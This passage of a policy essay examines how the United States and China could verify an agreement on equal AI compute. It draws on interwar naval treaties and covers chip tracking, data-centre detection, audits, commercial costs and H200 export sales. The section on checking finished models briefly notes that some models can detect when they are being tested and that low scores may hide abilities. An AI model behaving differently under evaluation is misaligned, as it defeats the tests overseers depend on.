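Governments also used treaties to get information. The Admiralty wanted the 1935 naval agreement with Germany, which held the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, partly because it would provide firm facts about German shipbuilding, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968). The same study describes simpler agreements between Greece and Turkey in 1930 and between Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931. Their fleets and coastlines were too different for a ratio to make sense, so each country promised to tell the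 other six months before ordering or laying down a new warship. The United States and China could do the same for very large data centres without first agreeing on a unit of compute, and satellites would catch most of those that went unreported.

### Japan's heavier cruisers

The London treaty of 1930 capped Japan's total tonnage in light cruisers, so understating the weight of one ship left more tonnage for others. Japan declared 8,500 tons for each of the four *Mogami*-class cruisers. They were designed at 9,500 tons and displaced about 11,000 when finished, nearly 30 per cent more than declared. When naval intelligence passed on the declared figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's chief ship designer remarked that the Japanese must be lying or building in cardboard. His suspicion was justified, but nobody had the right to board the ships and check.

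Japan's navy had also designed the class so that larger guns could replace the original ones, and it fitted the larger guns from 1939, when no treaty applied. The four ships together had about 10,000 undeclared tons, roughly one extra cruiser, and two of them entered service only after the treaty had lapsed, so the effect on the naval balance was small.

American intelligence had similar trouble with the battleship *Yamato*. According to NavWeaps, the US naval attaché in Tokyo, Captain Fred Rogers, reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. He was right that Japan was planning very large warships, but the *Yamato*, laid down a year later, displaced more than 60,000 tons.

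Outside observers could therefore count ships accurately but could not estimate their tonnage well. That was good enough, because a few thousand hidden tons could not win a war at sea. An agreement needs enough checking to stop a cheat from gaining something important before the other side notices and responds.

A count of AI chips could be loose for the same reason, if the ceiling is high. *How to Catch a GPU* uses data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are probably in China, and the others belong to smaller or unknown owners. More work might reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which would be 5 per cent of the stock, or two weeks of growth at the present rate. If all of them were in China, they could increase its compute by about a quarter, or a little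 over two months of growth.

Parity at a high level is easier to check than a halt, because hidden chips would matter far more if everyone else had stopped using theirs. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

### The trade-off between proof and secrecy

Between the wars the same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so observation from outside proved little. Inspectors could have helped, since Allied inspectors had checked German disarmament closely after 1919 and even the French admitted that the system worked.

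But the British government did not want inspectors in its own depots. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it had promised to defend France against a German attack. If French inspectors saw what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have less faith in that promise. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

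Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from cases like these. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating doesn't pay. It must also not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned, to attack or to build faster, than keep the agreement. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, they write the first requirement as:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, say a month, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it in that month if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward a cheat loses when caught, *G* is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of a month's work. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating and the right side is the expected profit. The table uses the invented values *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 2.

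| Chance that a secret programme succeeds each month | Chance of detection needed each month |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 59% |

The second requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. If a 59 per cent chance of detection requires letting inspectors see things that would help their side win a war or a race, no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and there is no deal.

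Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If a Chinese ministry or an American AI company turned inspectors away, it might also be protecting its secrets rather than hiding a violation, and the other government would find it hard to tell which.

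Negotiators can sometimes narrow the inspections instead. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, including those with stealth and radar technology. The 1987 treaty provided for intrusive checks but protected the most sensitive sites. American officials had devised a sensor for the exit of a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the others.

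### Chip production and sales

New chips are the easiest part of AI to check, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a supply chain in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

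The paper sets out a three-part system. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre they already monitor. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines go anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. According to the paper, this is technically sufficient today because governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. Six of the eight proposals the paper compares include tracking of chip production.

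The analysis leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is most of the problem for these two countries. China would want its own people, or inspectors it trusted, to see the records of a Taiwanese company that mainly supplies its rival. The United States would want the same access to Chinese chip factories, which Beijing built partly to escape American control. Still, inspectors would learn little about how a factory makes its chips by counting the finished ones, so the secrets at risk are modest compared with those at risk later.

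### The location of large data centres

Once inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for existing ones. Owners would declare most of these, leaving inspectors to find the rest.

The usual estimate is that open sources can find a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws roughly 10 megawatts. It comes from one project that trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the project's sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below it. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that a single study can show that sites of that size are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The paper concludes that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,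 although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement. At a third of top speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the Claude models of 2026 needed. They would take about three and a half days to perform 10²⁴, the ceiling on training in the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues. A site ten times as large could do 10²⁶ in five weeks. Governments could tolerate missing a few small sites under equal ceilings on total compute, but they could not be sure that a very low limit on training was being kept.

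Nuclear inspectors have run into the same problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system of each type: those for preventing the spread of weapons, limiting arsenals and banning tests. But an earlier system for preventing the spread of weapons focused on governments' declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

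*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, they could locate chips by having them answer signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip less than 300 kilometres away. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and today's chips may not protect that key well enough against a determined government.

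### What the chips are doing

Unlike equal ceilings on total compute, equal limits on training require knowing what the chips are computing. Since the same chips also serve customers, the AI case under training limits starts to resemble that of the interwar air forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to restrain a military competition without losing the technology's civilian value.

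One proposal in the *Mechanisms* report is to audit how data centres use their chips. A data centre would log everything its chips do, and inspectors would check parts of the log by rerunning some of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. The owner would then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. In 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours, and if inspectors confirm 95 per cent of them, 3.6 million remain. At a third of top speed, those could perform:

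3.6 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need nearly two years of such gaps, so the audit would make such a run very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit into one week's gaps. The calculation covers a single site, and a country could spread a run across several, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps at every site.

Another approach limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions with a finished model send out mostly text. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of 128 chips and only slow links between groups. The owner could then keep serving customers, but large training runs would become very inefficient. The *Mechanisms* report suggests that this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

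A third idea is a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks that its work matches what the owner declared. If someone tampers with the processor, it destroys the chip. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it on tens of millions of chips, and persuading each government that the other had not built in a back door, would take longer.

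Most methods of this kind needed years of research as of November 2024, the date on the report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still lists chip-use monitoring among the methods that need substantial research before they can be used. Inspectors with more access can rely less on technology, and the draft agreement would give them continuing physical access to the chips in its early years. But daily on-site inspection is also the kind that companies and armies least want.

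### Research and finished models

Research is much harder to observe. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them using less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. Verification may still be partly possible, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need far more compute. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably in the tens of thousands.

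Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and the most promising are fairly traditional. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could watch likely offenders, and inspectors could interview researchers. Scher guesses that a credible legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

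Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research instead of the research itself. They would read the code for every large training run at a monitored site and check for undeclared methods. A country could then use a secret discovery only on hidden chips, so an accurate count of chips would limit the damage from research that inspectors missed.

That safeguard will weaken as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project now needs rare experts, who can be interviewed or choose to reveal it. Scher expects that a future project might need only chips and a capable model.

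A finished model is the hardest thing to check, mainly because tests could show that a country had broken a ceiling on capability but not that it had kept to one. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since better prompting or a little more training may bring it out. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Inspectors would also have to be sure that they had the right model and not a weaker one. Chips with a protected area that runs only code approved by both sides could help with that, and simple versions are close to ready.

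Scher suggests using tests as an alarm. If a country's models improved much faster than its declared compute and methods could explain, the other side would have grounds to ask questions, though not proof of a violation.

### Equal rivals and a leader with more to reveal

When rivals are equal, each side learns roughly as much from inspections as it reveals. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. But parity may make it harder to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In Gan's model, rivals of similar strength have less time to answer a breakout and so need more monitoring, which exposes more secrets. An equal rival also has the chips and staff to use a stolen idea immediately.

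Inspections would reveal more to the country that is behind. The best American companies have years of unpublished methods, so a Chinese inspector who read their training code would learn far more than an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own draft agreement. The United States could lose much of its lead through inspections before the ceiling had any effect.

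China has its own reasons for refusing inspections, which would expose political and military secrets there but mainly technical ones in the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that controls the press and uses the same sites for military or internal security work. Most American data centres belong to companies, and outsiders already know a good deal about them. An exact count of China's chips might also reveal that it had fewer good ones than its rivals had assumed, and show which ones were smuggled in.

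Counting chips exposes relatively little of what the leading country wants to keep secret. Checking what the chips compute exposes more, and reading research code exposes nearly all of it. The easiest checks to carry out are also the easiest to accept, which is a good reason to base parity on compute.

Military sites would still be hard to verify. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran handled a similar problem by monitoring reactors and enrichment plants closely and leaving military bases mostly alone. An AI agreement could let each side send a fixed number of chips to closed military sites. Inspectors would count the chips as they arrived but would not see how they were used. With equal allowances, both governments would know how many chips were at closed sites.

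Automated checks could protect secrets elsewhere, as the missile sensor did. Software could read a company's code and report only whether it broke a rule. An independent inspectorate could do the same, and Coe and Vaynman think this would, in principle, remove the trade-off altogether. In practice, both governments would have to believe that the inspectors were honest and that the other side had not recruited any of them, and the inspections in Iraq give them little reason to.

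### What could be checked, and when

The table sets out when the two countries could check each kind of equality, assuming that both had decided to allow it.

| Kind of equality | What each side would need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large new data centres | That no large site appears without notice | Now, mostly by satellite |
| High equal ceilings on total compute | The number and type of chips, to within several per cent | Now, with inspectors at chip factories and data centres |
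| Equal limits on large training runs, around 10²⁶ FLOP | What the chips at every large site are doing | After some years of preparation |
| Equal limits on small training runs, around 10²⁴ FLOP | What almost every cluster of AI chips is doing | Not with confidence |
| Equal research knowledge | What researchers have found and not published | Not possible |
| Equal capability | The most that each finished model can do | Not with present tests |

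Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about the fourth row. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But its aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it might still do that if a few forbidden training runs went just above 10²⁴ FLOP. Two rivals who wanted proof of equality would be harder to satisfy. Equal bans on military uses, such as the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, would be about as hard to check as research, because the proof would be inside command systems that neither government is likely to open to the other's inspectors.

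The arrangement in the second row most resembles the 1922 treaty, but it would not work with outside observation alone. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. Inspectors would have to do the checking that attachés and newspapers did for battleships.

Better technology can change what governments can agree on. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in a similar negotiation in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile launchers from above. In Baker's history of nuclear inspections, every strong system grew out of a weaker one, which suggests starting small. Inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the Americans and Soviets accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

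Vaynman argues in a later book that changes of leadership or unrest at home can also make agreements possible, and that governments expecting deception then take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. The Soviet Union fits this argument well, since it accepted missile inspections under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

The stock of chips is growing so fast that records started now would soon cover most of it. If the two governments recorded every new chip from today, and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, existing chips would make up only about 9 per cent of the total in two years, and today's missing million would make up a fraction of 1 per cent. At that rate, each year without records adds more unrecorded chips than all the earlier years together.

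## The commercial value of AI

The limits agreed at the Washington conference in 1922 saved every government there the cost of building and crewing battleships, and those governments lost no income. A ceiling on AI could cost both sides money, because a company that gives up an AI data centre loses business, and its country loses economic output as well as military strength. The commercial value of AI could therefore rule out an agreement even if the two governments trusted each other and could count each other's chips.

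### Battleships and data centres in numbers

HMS *Nelson*, one of the two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain to build, cost about £7.5 million, or $36 million. The US Navy's total spending fell from about $650 million in fiscal year 1921 to about $333 million two years later, and Britain's naval budget fell from about £82 million in 1921–22 to £58 million in 1923–24. The treaty accounts for only part of these cuts, because both navies were still shrinking after the war, but neither government had to weigh the savings against lost trade.

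Chan (2026) told the House select committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion in AI this year. After inflation, that is more than fifty times the American naval budget of 1921.

| | Capital ships, about 1921 | AI computing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one large unit | $36 million for the *Nelson*, about $700 million in today's money | $4 billion for 100,000 H100s at $40,000 each |
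| Annual spending | $650 million for the whole US Navy | $650 billion for four American companies |
| Spending as a share of the American economy | Just under 1% | About 2% |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Shareholders, lenders and customers |
| Sales | None | $107.6 billion in one quarter for Nvidia's data-centre products |

Nvidia reported sales for the quarter that ended in October that were 110 per cent higher than a year earlier. Most of that money came from data-centre owners, so the figure is better evidence of what they hope to earn than of what their customers pay them. The customers appear to be paying too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

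Battleships made money for the companies that built them. Three American shipbuilders hired a lobbyist, William Shearer, who went to the Geneva cruiser talks of 1927 and worked against an agreement. He sued them in 1929 for more than $250,000 in unpaid fees, and the Senate investigated. Shearer probably made little difference to the outcome, but the shipyards had the same motive to oppose an agreement that chipmakers would have today. A shipyard had only one customer for its battleships, so nobody else lost anything when that customer stopped buying, whereas banks, hospitals and software companies all buy AI.

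The earlier example of a leader choosing between racing and an equal ceiling can include this. It assumed that racing cost each country 10 points per period. If that cost is *c*, racing is worth 80 + *S* − 2*c* to the leader, where *S* is the share it expects in the second period, and the ceiling is still worth 120. The leader concedes if:

*S* < 40 + 2*c*

When racing brings in more money than it costs, *c* is negative.

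| Net effect of racing on each country, per period | The leader concedes if it expects a share below |
|---|---|
| Costs 20 | 80 |
| Costs 10 | 60 |
| Costs nothing | 40 |
| Earns 10 | 20 |

In the last row, a leader that expected to end up far behind would still race. There would also be less to gain from a deal. When racing costs 10, the two countries together save 40 points by stopping, which leaves room for a deal even when their forecasts differ. When racing earns 10, they lose 40 by stopping, so they could agree only if both were unusually pessimistic about their own chances or both feared a disaster. In the earlier example, a leader that stood to lose 400 points in a disaster would concede once it put the risk above 5 per cent. If racing earned money, it would concede only above 15 per cent.

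Nobody knows yet whether AI will be profitable. If the $650 billion turned out to be a bad investment, racing would lose money, and many companies would be glad of an excuse to stop. The naval powers were in a recession when they met in 1921 to negotiate limits on their fleets.

### The argument against counting and capping

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the most sweeping version of the commercial objection. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, published it in July 2026. The argument begins with the point that arms control counts a class of weapons and puts a ceiling on it. Dodge and Hochberg call this "count-and-cap" logic and think it rests on a misunderstanding of AI, which is a general-purpose technology. In their view, the contest is between industrial bases competing for inputs,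 namely compute, chip factories, talent and energy.

They then argue that none of these inputs is suited to a cap. One model might help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist on the same day, and an inspector counting chips could not tell these uses apart. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China the inputs while they still control them, which would be for five to ten years according to the estimates they cite. In a note at the end of the paper, they disclose that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part that sets out this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

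Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation is hard to reconcile with their argument. They want strict controls on everything China could use, including chips already in circulation, but nobody can limit China's chips without a fair idea of how many it has. A strict export control itself limits one country's chips, and customs officers have to enforce it without seeing inside that country's data centres. To show that the present controls leak, the paper cites three men charged in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that tried to rent such chips through cloud services. Inspectors who could follow each chip from the factory, with both governments' consent, should lose track of fewer.

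Dodge and Hochberg's remarks on commerce contain three claims: that limits would reduce growth, that nobody can tell civilian use from military use, and that private companies hold the assets. They argue directly only for the second. They mostly imply the others, through their call to go as quickly as possible and their warning that one private company can now find security holes faster than governments can.

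### What a ceiling would cost

One reply to the worry about growth is that a ceiling could limit frontier training without restricting everyday use. The direct cost would be small. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100,000 H100s, about a third of 1 per cent of the American stock, for five weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $170 million. Developers spend more than this on experiments, but a ceiling on training runs would leave nearly all chips free to serve customers.

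A training ceiling would resemble the naval holiday in one respect. Developers train new models partly because their rivals do, and all of them would save money if they stopped together.

The larger cost would come later and fall mostly on American companies. Chan notes that they earn far more from their models than Chinese developers do, because they charge for access. Under a common ceiling, free Chinese models would catch up in four to nine months, and many customers would switch, as some already have. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's free model. The four American companies also planned their data centres expecting better models to bring in more customers, so the ceiling would reduce the value of chips they have already bought.

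The line between training and use is also getting harder to draw. When a company uses thousands of copies of a finished model to design its successor, the chips are doing inference. A rule that exempted everyday use would exempt this work too, and the United States could do seven times as much of it as China. A ceiling on all chips would close that gap, but it would also limit how much hospitals and banks could use AI. That ceiling would be the easiest limit to check and the most expensive to obey. A cheaper limit would require inspectors who can tell what the chips are doing.

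Washington has shown that it will accept a commercial cost to limit AI, provided the limit falls on China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, though many American buyers are exempt. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is 10 to 14 per cent of sales at their present rate.

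Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that other customers' orders would make up the difference. The government could accept the rule because demand for chips exceeds supply. An equal ceiling would be a harder choice because it would also limit those other customers.

### Precedents for limiting a valuable technology

Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inspector can't tell a civilian computation from a military one by looking at a chip. This makes any agreement to limit only military AI unworkable. It is a much smaller problem for a ceiling on total compute, which would apply whatever the chips were doing, just as the 1922 treaty limited battleships regardless of their purpose.

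Governments have regulated valuable technologies before. Nuclear reactors produce about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert the fuel to bombs. Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from the same history, because after President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes in 1953, some of the material and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, supports their view, since the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

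Suppliers and inspectors tightened the rules after that, and only a handful of countries have built nuclear weapons since. But inspectors can learn something about the purpose of uranium by measuring its enrichment, since most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. Computing has no such measure. The closest is the size of a training run, which reflects how capable a model may become, not how its owner will use it. The treaty behind the inspections also lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else who signs, so it is not a model for parity.

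The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging example because it restricted the product itself. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Governments first agreed to halve production and later to end it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation but publicly supported international limits in 1986. Two years later it announced that it would leave the business.

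Enforcement also worked when it was tested in China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and the following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Factories there had broken the rules for profit, and anyone with instruments downwind could detect the chemical. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

The comparison has limits because CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, the company expected to sell the substitutes, and CFCs had no great military value. A country that gave up frontier training would have no substitute to sell, and its rival would gain a good deal by cheating. The most useful features of the Montreal Protocol to copy are probably those that changed countries' incentives, such as the slower schedule for poorer countries and the trade restrictions on countries that did not join. In AI,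 the governments that control the supply of chips could impose similar restrictions.

### Companies that asked for limits

Private ownership of AI makes a ceiling harder to adopt, but governments can still regulate it. The November rule shows that Washington can tell companies where their chips may go. A ceiling on new purchases would be much easier to impose than making owners scrap what they already have, since the American Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Some owners have asked for limits.

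In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while the United States kept its export controls.

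Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could build the next AI, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help, and would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. He called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity came the same month.

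According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei said in early December that he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

Karpf replied to the September essay that companies have an interest in the rules they propose. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The suspicion is reasonable, although DuPont's support for limits also served its business, and the ozone treaty worked. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also thinks that careful companies can raise standards across the industry by winning recruits and customers. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and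 he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

This probably works best where companies compete for the same people, and it may do little in Beijing. The companies' proposals are a bigger problem for parity. Amodei's plan would slow American developers and keep the chip controls on China. A global freeze at present levels would hold China at about a seventh of American compute. Leading companies have shown that a profitable industry can accept limits, but none of these proposals would make the United States and China equal.

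### The H200 sales

The H200 chip came closest to testing whether commerce alone could narrow the gap. It calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The United States barred its export to China until Trump, after meeting Xi in 2025, said he would allow sales to approved customers. In January 2026 Washington began to consider applications case by case. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that each chip had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, which collected a 25 per cent tariff.

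By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200s, but no chips had arrived. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* attributes this to Beijing, which had told companies to pause their orders while it reviewed the country's dependence on American chips. In July Chinese officials relaxed their position a little. They wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*, but still meant to make the country self-sufficient. The same month an American commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

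By August, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to two people cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before.

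The table adds these quantities to China's stock of roughly 4 million H100-equivalents and leaves the American stock at 29 million. The second row assumes that five companies received 10,000 chips each, and the last row assumes that all ten could buy 100,000.

| H200s added to China's stock | Increase in China's compute | American lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.3 to 1 |
| 50,000, roughly what companies have received | 1% | 7.2 to 1 |
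| 200,000, the most that Beijing reportedly meant to approve | 5% | 6.9 to 1 |
| 600,000, the reported stock in Hong Kong | 15% | 6.3 to 1 |
| 1 million, the possible American limit | 25% | 5.8 to 1 |

Even the million chips in the last row would not have changed the balance for long. If American compute doubles every seven months, it grows by about 3 million H100-equivalents a month, so it would grow by a million in about ten days.

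The Hong Kong figure may also be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. At about $30,000 each, that is only 80,000 chips. The rest must have come from other quarters or by other routes, unless the anonymous sources were wrong.

Demand in China was strong. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was selling on China's unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion, AsiaOne reports. If each card had a fifth of an H200's speed, the order would add as much compute as the whole reported stock in Hong Kong.

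The two governments, rather than the market, decided how many chips crossed the border. Washington limited sales to protect its lead, and Beijing refused most of what Washington allowed. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. That preference is a problem for any plan to reach equal compute by selling China the chips, because China may not want a parity that the United States could end by stopping sales.

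### Parity through trade alone

Parity would require far larger chip sales than those of the H200. In the earlier example, the two countries came within 16 per cent of each other in 23 months by splitting new chips evenly, and China had to acquire about 148 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly 250 times the reported stock in Hong Kong. Even at $10,000 for each H100-equivalent, well below the price of an H200, they would cost about $1.5 trillion, roughly five times the $295 billion cost of Beijing's planned national data-centre grid. Without an agreement, no American government is likely to permit such sales, and Chinese companies could not pay for them.

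Commerce has done more to narrow the gap in models. Chan attributes China's small lag to efficient design, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy, and that some of the training may have taken place in foreign data centres. The November rule targets such rentals. If Washington also stops developers from copying American models, the lag could grow again.

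Chinese models may still reach rough equality for ordinary customers. According to Chan, they have already passed American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company that wants a cheap assistant for its staff may not care which country has the best model, but generals, intelligence agencies and a government that feared a sudden breakout would. Equality through trade would have no ceiling or inspectors, so neither side could count on it once the other stopped trading.

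China's other route is to make the chips itself. Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, Chan reports, whereas Nvidia held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest chip this year and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, 500,000 of its own, though each is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Chinese foundries aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a year to 100,000 within one to two years. World compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, or nearly elevenfold in two. China would therefore gain on the rest of the world if its foundries achieved this fivefold increase in one year, but if they took two, it would fall further behind unless each of its chips also became more than twice as powerful.
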